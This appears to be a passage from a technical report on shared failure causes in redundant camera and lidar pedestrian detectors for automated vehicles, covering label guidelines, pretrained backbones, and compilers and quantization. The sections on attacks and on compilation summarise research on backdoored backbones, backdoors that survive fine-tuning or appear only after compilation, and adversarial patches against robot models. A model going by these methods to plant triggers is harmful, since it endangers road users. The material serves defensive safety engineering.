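If the test fleet never drove in heavy rain at night, neither network could learn what pedestrians look like in those conditions. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a similar gap in a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The developers of a road-sign detector for British roads have about 52,000 images from Germany and find too few with heavy rain, so they add artificial rain with a generative model. This can help one detector, but if a second channel is trained on rain from the same generator, both may do badly in real rain that looks different.

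Labels can omit dangerous cases even when annotators follow the guideline perfectly. The KITTI dataset has a separate class for sitting people, sets a minimum height of 25 pixels, and marks some regions "don't care" instead of labeling the people in them. If the camera's focal length is 700 pixels, an adult 1.7 meters tall falls below the minimum at about 48 meters, but a child 1.1 meters tall falls below it at about 31 meters. If the vendor applies the same exclusions to the lidar data, both the camera and lidar networks may learn to ignore a child 35 meters away.

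Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 unlabeled pedestrians who met the height rule and stood outside the "don't care" regions. Without those two restrictions, the count was 683, so the rules excluded 455 people, about twice as many as the annotators overlooked. Even the new labels covered only people who were standing, walking or running, so they would omit someone lying in the road after a fall.

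Annotators can also repeat an error. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car on a highway moves about 3 meters. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten sequences from each of three driving datasets. Annotators had apparently fitted boxes to the lidar points without allowing for when the lidar recorded them. Some boxes were 2.5 meters out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. Boxes in one dataset tended to be too far forward, and those in the other two too far back.

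The error grew with speed, and the study left out objects slower than 3 meters per second. A walking pedestrian moves about 15 centimeters during a scan, but a scooter rider at 6 meters per second moves 60 centimeters. If the vendor draws boxes in the lidar data and copies them to the camera images, both networks can learn to place such riders too far back, perhaps outside the vehicle's path. Comparing A with B would not reveal this error, because their outputs would match.

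When a model labels the training data automatically, its systematic errors become errors in that data. Suppose a model labels the camera images, and the developers copy its labels to the lidar range images from the same moments. If the model misses people crouching beside parked cars, they are labeled as background in both datasets, and the camera and lidar networks both learn to ignore them.

### Random and systematic label errors

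A detector learns roughly what fraction of similar-looking examples have the label "pedestrian". If a vendor fails to label 10 percent of pedestrians at random, that fraction is about 0.9 for every kind of pedestrian. This lowers the detector's confidence, but if it reports a pedestrian whenever its estimate exceeds 0.5, it will still report most of them. If the vendor instead omits every scooter rider, the fraction is close to 1 for people on foot and close to 0 for scooter riders, so the detector misses scooter riders.

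Suppose that 1 percent of the people in a vehicle's path ride scooters and another 1 percent use wheelchairs. With perfect labels, each channel misses 1 percent of every group, and the channels fail independently on any given person. The table compares ways of losing 1 percent of the labels. Suppose also that random losses raise the miss rate to 1.5 percent for everyone, and that omitting a group raises the miss rate to 51 percent for that group alone.

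| Missing labels | Each channel misses | Both miss, per 10,000 people | B misses, given A misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 1% at random in both datasets | 1.5% | 2.3 | 1.5% |
| Scooter riders in both datasets | 1.5% | 27 | 18% |
| Scooter riders for A, wheelchair users for B | 1.5% | 2.0 | 1.3% |

In the last three rows, each channel performs equally well on its own, but omitting scooter riders from both datasets causes 12 times as many joint misses as omitting the same number of labels at random. If the two datasets omit different groups, joint misses are about as rare as with random omissions.

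Whether a labeling error is systematic also depends on the sensor. If the vendor tends to overlook people in dark coats, channel A can learn to ignore them. Channel B uses range images, which contain no color, so the missing labels follow no pattern in its data. But both sensors record shape, so both channels can learn to ignore people who are crouching or riding scooters if the vendor tends to overlook them. An engineer should therefore look first for omitted groups that are recognizable in both kinds of data.

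Random annotation errors can do some harm to redundancy, because they make some inputs harder than others. *Every human makes mistakes*, a thesis that tested two common detectors, found that annotation noise harmed the detection of small objects more than that of large ones. If both channels become worse at detecting distant pedestrians, who appear small, they will miss more of the same people.

### Experiments with damaged training data

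In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues tested how well a group of networks copes with faults in shared training data. They mislabeled, deleted or duplicated a random part of the images, trained seven different networks on the resulting dataset, and took a majority vote. The table shows the accuracy on German traffic signs and on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, when the faults affected 30 percent of the images.

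| Damage | Signs, vote of seven | Signs, best single network | Photographs, vote of seven | Photographs, best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| Duplicated | 92.0% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| Deleted | 88.3% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 79.4% |
| Wrong labels | 91.6% | 89.0% | 79.9% | 72.7% |

Wrong labels on 30 percent of the traffic signs reduced the accuracy of the group of networks by less than one percentage point, but the best single network lost almost six. The wrong labels were spread randomly across the other 42 of the 43 kinds of sign, so for each kind of sign the correct label was still about 100 times as common as any particular wrong one.

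All seven networks learned from the same wrong labels, but they seldom agreed on a wrong answer. In one example with 30 percent wrong labels, four of the seven still recognized a 70 km/h sign. With 50 percent, four misread it, but each gave a different wrong answer, so the disagreement could have triggered a warning. If the annotators had consistently confused 70 km/h signs with 20 km/h signs, all seven would probably have learned the same mistake.

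Random damage still affected some classes more than others. When Chan and colleagues deleted 30 percent of the photographs at random, the effect was largest for cats, which the networks often misclassified as dogs or frogs. The same combination of networks was more likely to fail on cats than on other classes.

Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, tested three object detectors on real traffic images, simulated traffic and chest X-rays. They removed, moved, duplicated or mislabeled the bounding boxes of 10 or 30 percent of the objects. A majority vote of the three detectors scored 34 percent higher on average than the individual detectors, but in simulated traffic the best single detector beat the vote. The scoring measure penalizes serious confusions, such as confusing a person with a train, more than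 minor ones. Duplicate boxes did the least harm. Boxes of the wrong size and position seemed to cause the most serious confusions for small objects, such as people and stop signs.

Both experiments damaged the data at random, so they support only the part of the argument about random damage. Researchers could test the part about systematic damage by deleting every label for one kind of pedestrian and counting how many pedestrians the detectors all miss. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) provides some indirect evidence. It examined three datasets used in fairness research and found that systems that shared training data often failed the same individuals and racial groups. This fits the calculation above, but it gives no estimate for pedestrian detectors.

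### When the test labels have the same gap

The most damaging consequence of a shared guideline is that it can hide the failures it causes. Suppose the engineer tests A and B on 10,000 people, 100 of whom ride scooters, and the training labels for both channels omitted scooter riders. From the table, the two channels will miss about 27 of the same people, 26 of them on scooters. If the test labels also omit scooter riders, the software will count only one joint miss. The engineer will conclude that B shares 1 percent of A's misses, when the true figure is 18 percent. A larger test set from the same vendor will repeat the error and make the estimate look more precise.

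Such a test also penalizes correct behavior, because each channel detects about 49 of the 100 scooter riders and the software scores these detections as false alarms. Developers who then train the networks to raise fewer false alarms will make them worse at detecting scooter riders. But developers can also use these false alarms to find the missing labels. Both channels will detect about 24 of the 100 riders, so someone should look at every recording where A and B both report a pedestrian and the labels show none.

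Inaccurate boxes in the test set also distort the results. Justo Miro and colleagues moved the boxes in a test set by random amounts similar to the errors they had measured, without changing the detector. Its average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 30.5 to 26.0 percent. The detector had originally beaten an earlier leading method by only 2.3 points.

In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the final test data, which protects against developers choosing easy cases. But an independent team that follows the old guideline will still leave out the same people. The test labels for A and B need their own guideline, based on whom the vehicle must not hit.

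### Checking the datasets for A and B

The check starts with a record of each dataset's provenance. For every recording, engineers should note the vehicle, route and date. For every label, they should note the vendor, the guideline version and any model that proposed or corrected it. For every synthetic image, they should note the generator. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to look for dataset insufficiencies and their root causes. For a redundant system, engineers should also compare the records for both channels and the test set.

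Engineers can measure what share of the encounters in network A's training data also occur in network B's. Camera and lidar images look too different to compare pixel by pixel, so it is better to match them by time and location. For two camera channels, software can also search for near-duplicate images. The test set needs the same check against both training sets, because a test encounter that closely resembles one in both sets makes the networks look more reliable than they are.

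Datasets with no encounters in common can still lack the same situations. Hawkins's example lists six conditions, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a coverage measure that can check a few conditions at a time. Taken in pairs, the six conditions give only 183 combinations. Any of these combinations missing from the training data for both A and B is a possible common cause. But the measure covers only listed conditions, so it won't reveal a lack of wheelchair users unless wheelchair use is on the list.

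For each clause in the annotation guidelines, the engineer should ask which people it leaves unlabeled and whether the vehicle would have to brake for them. The important clauses cover minimum size, posture, partly hidden people, groups of people, and regions to ignore. Ambiguous wording deserves as much attention as explicit exclusions. Ron and colleagues note that programmers with similar training or reference materials tend to misread an unclear specification in the same way, and annotators may do the same with a guideline. Giving both vendors the same borderline images would reveal some of these misreadings, particularly if someone outside both companies judges the answers.

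**Independent relabeling.** New annotators should mark every person in a random sample without seeing the old labels or guideline. If the old labels omit a group that makes up 1 percent of people, a sample of 300 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of that group. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten, enough to suggest a pattern.

Careful relabeling is slow. Penquitt and colleagues report about 104 seconds of work per box to find and outline people and another 125 to check what the box contained, so 300 boxes would take about 19 hours. They also tried a simpler check, in which 11 people answered only whether a box contained a pedestrian. This introduced several hundred new errors, and they concluded that low-quality relabeling adds more errors than it removes. Larger projects are still feasible. *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection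 Datasets* (2022) describes one in which trained annotators relabeled five kinds of object in 80,000 images.

Software can suggest which labels to check first. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), for example, trains a model on simulated label errors to find real ones. Penquitt and colleagues tested several other tools that compare a detector's predictions with the existing labels. One detector's predictions exposed at most 186 of 330 missing or badly placed labels, and another's exposed at most 260. These tools cannot find people whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked, and those are the people that redundant components are most likely to miss together.

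If relabeling reveals an omitted group, the engineer can test how much the omission contributes to joint misses by retraining channel B on corrected labels while leaving A unchanged. Both channels must then run on a test set with corrected labels. In the scooter example, joint misses would fall from 27 to about 1.5 per 10,000 people, so the omission accounted for about 94 percent of them. B's misses can change between training runs even with the same labels, so the engineer should also retrain it several times on the old labels. If the joint misses disappear only with the corrected labels, the developers should correct A's labels too.

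### What separate data and vendors cost

The University of Tsukuba's Laboratory for System Dependability lists using different training datasets as one way to diversify versions of a learned component. A different dataset can come from new recordings, a second labeling vendor or a second annotation guideline, and each addresses a different cause of shared failures.

| Shared cause | New recordings | Second vendor | New guideline |
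|---|---|---|---|
| Situation missing from both datasets | can help | no help | no help |
| Guideline excludes people | no help | no help | can help |
| Vendor repeats an error | no help | can help | helps if the wording caused it |
| One model labels both datasets | no help | helps if it does not use the same model | no help |

New recordings are the most expensive of these. A vehicle with both sensors records each encounter for both channels, and the vendor can often use one box for both. If A and B need separate encounters, the same amount of driving gives each channel half as many, and each box can be used for only one channel. Keeping the original amount of data per channel would double the driving and the number of boxes. Drawing a box took 44 seconds with the fastest method Penquitt and colleagues tested, so 100,000 extra boxes would take about 1,200 hours, before any checking.

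Developers who cannot afford this must train each channel on less data. In the 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues, deleting 30 percent of the images raised the best single network's error rate from 5 to 14 percent on traffic signs and from 7 to 21 percent on photographs. The loss may be smaller for large driving datasets, but it can still cancel the benefit of separation, as it did when Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of letters. If separation raises each channel's miss rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, the share of A's misses that B also makes must fall by more than a third for joint misses to become rarer.

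Developers can add a second vendor without reducing the data per channel if both vendors label the same encounters, one for the camera and the other for the lidar. The developers pay for two sets of bounding boxes, but they can compare the sets and check every case where a person is labeled in only one.

For A and B, the developers should correct the guideline and obtain independent test labels before switching to separate recordings. The first two steps don't reduce the training data, and without the test labels the developers could not tell whether separate recordings had made joint misses rarer.

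## Shared pretrained backbones

After the labels are corrected, channels A and B can still share weaknesses because both networks started from the same pretrained backbone. This can happen even if different suppliers build the channels from separate data.

### How one backbone reaches both channels

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes a move from networks built for one driving task to foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Training such a model is expensive, so most teams start from an existing one. A carmaker could therefore buy channel A and channel B from different suppliers and still receive two models derived from the same pretrained weights.

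Models can share a backbone through several steps of derivation. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, a leading model-sharing site, are of models at least two derivations away from an original. Developers can also distill a model by training a new network to imitate it. *DriveZero* (2026) distills several vision foundation models into one driving backbone and uses the same weights for every camera. One weakness in that backbone could affect the processing of every camera's images, even though a diagram of the vehicle would show several cameras.

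A system diagram does not reveal that redundant channels share a pretrained backbone, because it shows only what runs in the vehicle, and the original backbone does not run there. Fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights differently in each channel, so the finished files do not match. Documentation often omits the parent model too. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that its field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified. More than 60 percent of the models name no parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimated that even among models with informative descriptions, fewer than half name their direct parent.

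### Missing features and misleading cues

A backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which later layers use to decide whether a pedestrian is present. If the backbone gives a crouching person and a trash bag the same features, no later layer can tell them apart. Developers cannot fix this if they freeze the backbone and train only the last layers. Fine-tuning all the weights can fix it, but only if the training data contain enough crouching people.

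An engineer can look for missing features with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's features. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used probes on models that answer questions about road scenes. On one spatial question at a distance of 5 meters, a model's accuracy was about chance, while the probe was almost always right. The features contained the information but the model did not use it, so a better backbone would probably not have helped. If probes for crouching people fail on both A and B, the shared backbone becomes a more likely cause.

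A backbone can also pass on a misleading cue to the models adapted from it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on the result, and adapted it to other tasks whose images contained no square. The adapted networks misclassified more images when the researchers added the square to their test images, although fine-tuning all the weights weakened the effect.

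Salman and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. Each training step changes its weights w according to

w_new = w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x

Here x is the input, y is its label, σ turns a score into a probability, and η is the step size. Each update changes w by a multiple of x. If the yellow square corresponds to a direction v and never appears in the fine-tuning data, so that v·x is zero for every image, then v·w never changes and fine-tuning leaves the square's effect on the score intact.

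Reliance on cues in ordinary photographs can also survive fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on images in which people appeared only with dogs, then fine-tuned it on images without people. Adding people to the test images still made it more likely to answer "dog". Similarly, a backbone pretrained mostly on images of cyclists riding their bicycles might not recognize a person pushing one, and fine-tuning on data without such people would not correct this.

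Developers can remove a cue if they know about it, but they cannot balance the fine-tuning data for a cue they have not noticed. When Salman and colleagues placed the yellow square at random across all classes of the fine-tuning data, the bias disappeared if they trained all the weights but remained if they trained only the last layer. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also corrected inherited biases with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data, often with little loss of performance.

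### Copies that stay close together

Fine-tuning usually moves a network only a short way from its starting point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained pairs of networks to classify clip art. The distance between two networks' weights was 178 when both started from the same pretrained weights and 822 when they started from random ones. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks gave a network that worked about as well as either, while averaging two trained from scratch gave a much worse one.

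Training on different kinds of images did not separate the copies. Neyshabur and colleagues averaged the weights of a network fine-tuned on clip art and one fine-tuned on photographs, and the result performed better than either network. Channels A and B also learn from different kinds of images, so that difference alone may not take them far from their shared starting weights. But range images differ more from photographs than clip art does, and nobody has repeated the test with range images.

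Closeness matters for safety only if the networks also fail together. The table shows the errors Neyshabur and colleagues counted. Its X-ray rows cover one of five diseases.

| Task and starting weights | Errors per network | Errors in common | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art, random | 6,175 | 5,359 | 87% |
| Clip art, same pretrained | 3,767 | 3,165 | 84% |
| Chest X-rays, random | 4,208 | 3,469 | 82% |
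| Chest X-rays, same pretrained | 4,309 | 3,732 | 87% |

On clip art, pretraining cut each network's errors by 39 percent and the shared errors by 41 percent. The error correlation ρ hardly changed, from 0.77 with random initialization to 0.79 with pretraining. On X-rays, which look much less like ImageNet photographs, pretraining made the errors for this disease overlap more without reducing their number. The overlap rose for all five diseases, and the number of shared errors rose for four.

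### Attacks and backdoors

An adversarial input is one altered to make a network fail. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) built 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones. They attacked the classifiers using only the backbone, changing each image slightly to move its features as far as possible from the originals. This worked almost as well as an attack with full access to the finished classifier.

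It also beat an attack that could only query the classifier, but Arakelyan and colleagues allowed that attack just ten queries per image, and such attacks normally need at least a thousand. They also made the altered images on one model derived from a backbone and used them to attack another model derived from the same backbone. These attacks were much less effective if the target's developers had retrained all its weights.

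The same weakness appears in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed an image patch on one version of OpenVLA and pasted it into the camera images of another version, fine-tuned on a wider set of tasks. The second version's success rate in simulation fell from 98 to 6 percent. It fell to 40 percent when they instead designed the patch on a version trained on real-robot data.

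Using different backbones partly protects redundant models from failing under the same attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that altered images often fooled models with related vision backbones but seldom fooled models with unrelated ones, even when the models shared a language component. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. Attacks designed on other backbones succeeded only 8 to 10 percent of the time against detectors built on DINOv2, a widely used vision model. Attacks designed on DINOv2 succeeded more often, 28 and 31 percent of the time, against detectors built on two other backbones.

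Someone who controls the backbone can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes a backbone modified so that any image with a small patch got nearly the same features as an example from the attacker's chosen class, while the features of other images stayed almost unchanged. A traffic-sign classifier built on the frozen backbone assigned the chosen class to 99 percent of images with the patch. In most of the paper's tests, accuracy on normal images fell by no more than one percentage point.

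Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) placed one in the parts of a robot model that fine-tuning changes least. After fine-tuning on clean data, the trigger still worked 95 percent of the time in one simulated test suite and 80 percent of the time on real robot tasks. With an earlier method, the trigger worked 32 and 37 percent of the time. Without the trigger, the robot completed 95.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 96.4 percent for an unmodified model, so ordinary testing would have raised little suspicion.

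To attack both A and B, an attacker needs a trigger that works on both sensors. A printed patch is almost invisible in a range image, so the trigger would have to be a shape. Two camera channels with one backbone would be much easier to attack. In either case, normal test drives contain no trigger, so a β estimated from them will not include failures caused by the backdoor. The engineer should list the backdoor as a separate cause, as with a shared power supply, and control it mainly by knowing where the weights came from.

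### When sharing still makes the pair safer

A strong backbone can reduce each channel's failures so much that joint failures become rarer even though β rises. The table applies the beta-factor equation to three hypothetical pairs, where p is the probability that one channel misses a pedestrian.

| Backbones | p | β | Both miss, per 10,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak, different | 0.02 | 0.2 | 43 |
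| One strong, shared | 0.005 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Two strong, different | 0.005 | 0.2 | 10 |

Replacing two weak backbones with one strong shared backbone makes β two and a half times as large but cuts p to a quarter, so joint misses fall by about 40 percent. An engineer who compared only β would choose the two weak backbones, the design with more joint misses. The shared backbone would be the worse choice only if its β exceeded about 85 percent.

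The clip-art networks show this benefit, but the X-ray networks show that it is not guaranteed. *Picking on the Same Person* questions whether sharing a backbone raises the overlap at all. It tested pairs of networks on photographs of celebrities, where one network detected earrings and the other necklaces. Pairs trained from scratch failed on the same person more often, relative to chance, than pairs built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The paper suggests that networks trained only on the celebrity photographs learned quirks of that dataset, while CLIP's broader training protected against them. Freezing the CLIP backbone led to more shared failures than fine-tuning it, which fits the idea that unchanged features carry shared weaknesses.

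These results are a good reason not to train detectors from scratch merely to make them different, but they don't justify using the same backbone twice, because the option in the third row of the table is better than either alternative. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme et al., 2020) compared ways of building groups of up to 15 networks for 19 image tasks. Groups that started from one pretrained model reached 73.7 to 75.6 percent accuracy, depending on how the researchers varied the fine-tuning. Groups from different pretrained models reached 76.8 percent. On altered versions of ImageNet, the advantage of different pretraining was 2.2 percentage points.

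Groups whose backbones differed only in the random seed used for pretraining reached 76.5 percent, so much of the gain did not require different pretraining data. These figures are accuracies of combined predictions and don't measure how often all members failed at once, but they suggest that a second backbone can help even if its developers used similar data.

### Checking where the weights came from

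The engineer should ask each supplier for the weight lineage of its network, meaning every model that contributed to the weights. The record should include the original backbone and its exact version, each later round of fine-tuning, any models whose weights were averaged in or that served as teachers for distillation, and the layers that stayed frozen. *Model Maps* (2026) offers a format for such records and applies it to 15 families of foundation models. The request should also cover updates, because a supplier can change the backbone after delivery. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives this as a reason for buyers to verify lineage themselves.

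Software can check part of the record. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of two models' weights. In a test on 15 language models, it found the right parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates and reported no false matches in 107 other comparisons. A heavily compressed copy of one model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. For image models, *Neural Lineage* (2024) describes a detector that can use weights, features or both.

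Tests that use only weights cannot detect distillation, because the new network learns its teacher's behavior with fresh weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from other models, but their score classes distilled models as unrelated. A backbone like DriveZero's would therefore seem to have no ancestors. If the supplier has no record of the teachers, the entry in the dependency matrix should stay "unknown" and count as shared.

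Another check compares the networks' features. The engineer runs A on camera images and B on range images of the same scenes, then measures how similar each network's features are for every pair of scenes. The networks' representations are similar if the same pairs of scenes have similar features in both. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure of this, runs from 0 to 1. For the clip-art networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 across layers when the networks shared pretrained weights, and was below 0.01 when they did not.

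However, low similarity is not evidence that failures are independent. The clip-art networks trained from scratch showed almost no similarity by this measure, yet each failed on about 87 percent of the other's errors. The comparison can reveal a common origin that a supplier did not report, but the engineer still has to count joint failures.

### Swapping one backbone

The most direct test is to retrain channel B from a different backbone and count the joint misses again. Channel A, the training data, the labels, the toolchain and the test encounters all stay the same. The new backbone must not share an ancestor with the old one, or the test may miss the effect of the shared backbone.

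Suppose A misses 500 of 100,000 pedestrians. With the old backbone, B also misses 500, including 250 that A misses. With the new backbone, B misses 600, but only 120 of those are also missed by A. The developers should keep the new backbone because the pair performs much better, even though B is slightly worse. If B instead missed 2,000 pedestrians, including 280 that A misses, the overlap would fall from 50 to 14 percent of B's misses, but the pair would be worse than with the old backbone because both would miss 280 pedestrians instead of 250.

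As in the test with corrected labels, the developers should train B several times from each backbone. If five runs with the old backbone give 230 to 270 joint misses each and five with the new one give 110 to 130, the choice of backbone probably explains the difference. If the counts overlap, the shared misses are more likely to come from the labels, the scenes, or something that both backbones learned in pretraining.

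Channel B is the better one to change. Most public backbones were pretrained on photographs, and the X-ray results suggest that such pretraining helps less on images that look very different. B may therefore lose little accuracy by starting from a backbone trained on lidar data, while A keeps the backbone that suits its camera.

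## Shared compilers, quantization and inference software

Even if channel B uses a different backbone, the same toolchain converts both networks to run on the vehicle's chip. A defect in any stage of that conversion can affect both channels.

### From the trained network to the chip

Conversion starts when developers export the network to a file that other tools can read. ONNX is the most widely adopted format, and nearly all pretrained models can be converted to it, according to *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025). In *FetaFix*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) warn that converting a model between frameworks can leave it unusable or considerably worse at its task. For example, an exporter might shift positions by half a pixel whenever a network enlarges its internal maps of the scene. Channels A and B would then both report small, distant pedestrians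 slightly to one side.

Next, a graph optimizer simplifies the network's graph, the sequence of operations it performs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show how a compiler can merge two operations into one:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1x + 0.2

The two sides of a compiler's rewrite rule are algebraically equal, but their computed results can differ in the last digits because each step is rounded. A mistake in a rule affects every network that contains the sequence of operations the rule replaces, and two detectors that share a backbone have most of their sequences in common.

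Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, commonly divides each weight by a step size s and rounds the result to a whole number, so the rounding error in the weight is at most s/2. With 8 bits and weights between −1 and 1, s is about 1/127 and the largest error is about 0.004. Intermediate values also need a fixed range, which developers choose by running sample recordings through the model. The chip cuts off anything outside that range. If the recordings for channels A and B come from the same drives and include nobody closer than 5 meters, both may cut off the large values that a very close pedestrian produces.

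The compiler translates the graph into machine instructions, often reordering additions and reusing memory to save time. If it reuses memory too early, it overwrites a value that the network still needs. It may do this in both channels if they have similar layers.

In the vehicle, the compiled networks depend on runtime libraries and ordinary code around them. If A and B share a preprocessing routine that drops the last few columns of every image, neither will detect a pedestrian at the right-hand edge. Another shared routine removes duplicate boxes after detection. With the wrong setting, it could delete the box around a child who steps into the road in front of an adult on the curb.

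### Defects that ordinary tests miss

A defect that changes only a few outputs is more likely to reach the road than one that corrupts every output, which developers fix after accuracy collapses in the first test after conversion. Suppose each channel misses 100 of 100,000 pedestrians, including five whom both miss, and a toolchain update makes both channels miss the same ten additional people. Joint misses triple from five to 15, but each channel's miss rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, which a test on 10,000 pedestrians could not distinguish from chance.

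Compilers can contain errors that cause no crash or warning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 of them in the compiler of PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks. In the year to April 2025, such errors made up 19 percent of the issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority, almost as large a share as crashes. Some depend on how a developer wrote the network. The most common kind, 22 percent of the total, involves operations that overwrite their own input. Others depend on the data, such as extreme values in a numerically sensitive operation, and could go unnoticed through thousands of ordinary street scenes.

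Testing tools designed for compilers miss most of these errors. Five leading tools together found 33.8 percent of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and none of the bugs in the step that builds the graph. A new tool based on the study found 23 more bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority.

Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, tested the ONNX project's own graph optimizer by running 130 public models before and after optimization. The optimizer should not change a model's outputs, but it did for 28 of 93 image classifiers and five of 30 models that detect or outline objects. No classifier's top-ranked label changed, so a developer who checked only that label would have missed the problem. In the worst case, a version of ResNet-50, the ten highest-ranked labels differed on 13 percent of images.

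Object detectors changed in a different way. After optimization, YOLOv3 found almost the same objects, with a detection score of 99.45 percent measured against the original model. But the average overlap between old and new boxes was only 85 percent, which is the overlap that a sideways shift of about 5 centimeters would produce for a pedestrian 60 centimeters wide. The vehicle would still brake after such a shift, but the average could include a few much larger shifts. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the differences to two defects: a silent change in the file format version and a faulty rule for merging operations.

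Small samples can also miss rare label changes. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers for two kinds of chip and compared the outputs on 100 random images each time. The numerical outputs always changed slightly, but no label did. In their later tests on whole test sets, ordinary networks kept the same label on 99.94 to 100 percent of images. At 99.94 percent, a random sample of 100 images has a 94 percent chance of showing no label changes.

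### Does quantization make both channels fail on the same inputs?

Quantization deliberately changes a network's numbers, so some answers will change even if the software has no defect. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes flips and counts them in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If quantization makes a detector miss 20 pedestrians it used to find and find 20 it used to miss, its accuracy stays the same but it has 40 flips. Researchers usually compare compression methods by average scores, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that these scores can hide disagreement on individual items.

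Flips are most likely where the network was already close to changing its answer. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) proves this for software that finds similar items in a database, and the argument also applies to a detector that reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds a threshold. Let the margin be the distance between score and threshold. For any value τ,

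P(flip) ≤ P(margin ≤ τ) + P(error ≥ τ)

If quantization almost never changes a score by as much as 0.02, and 0.3 percent of pedestrians have scores within 0.02 of the threshold, quantization can flip the result for little more than 0.3 percent of pedestrians.

How often quantization causes A and B to miss the same additional pedestrians depends on how many pedestrians are close calls for both. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians are close calls for both channels, and quantization makes each channel independently miss a random tenth of them. Each channel then has one new miss per 1,000 pedestrians, and both newly miss the same pedestrian once per 10,000. That is 100 times as often as if the new misses were independent across all pedestrians, even though the rounding errors in A and B are unrelated. If the channels have different close calls, they have no new misses in common.

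A change in just one detector's output can also create a joint miss. Suppose A misses 100 people and B detects 95 of them, 40 by a narrow margin. If quantization makes B miss four of those 40, joint misses rise from five to nine. Quantization will also turn some narrow misses into detections, so the total could instead fall.

Sharing a backbone might increase the risk of common failures, because very coarse quantization could erase some of the small differences that fine-tuning created between channels. For example, if the quantized weights can only be multiples of one seventh, then 0.41 in channel A and 0.45 in channel B both become about 0.43.

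These arguments give reasons to expect overlap, but the studies of flips in single networks do not measure how large it is. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* compared two digit classifiers of different numerical precision but did not identify which of their shared errors quantization had caused. For A and B, the engineer can run the original and quantized versions of both channels on the same encounters and count joint misses before and after quantization.

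### Backdoors that appear after compilation

Chen and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the tiny numerical changes that compilation causes. They built image classifiers that responded to a small trigger patch only after being compiled with official, unmodified compilers. The compiled classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer on 97 to 100 percent of images with the patch. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the uncompiled models, and compilation changed fewer than one in 1,000 answers on normal images.

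Comparing a channel before and after conversion on ordinary recordings would therefore not reveal such a backdoor. A second toolchain may limit the damage. A backdoor that Chen and colleagues designed for one combination of compiler and chip worked 99.8 percent of the time on that combination and no better than chance on five others. But some attacks prepared for one combination also worked on all the others, so a second toolchain is unreliable protection and does not replace knowing where the weights came from.

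Similar behavior can arise without an attacker. Chen and colleagues searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for patterns that changed the answer only after compilation, and found them in 31. They started from inputs chosen to make the model's top two answers almost equal, so the result does not show how often ordinary images would have this effect.

### A compiler defect in service

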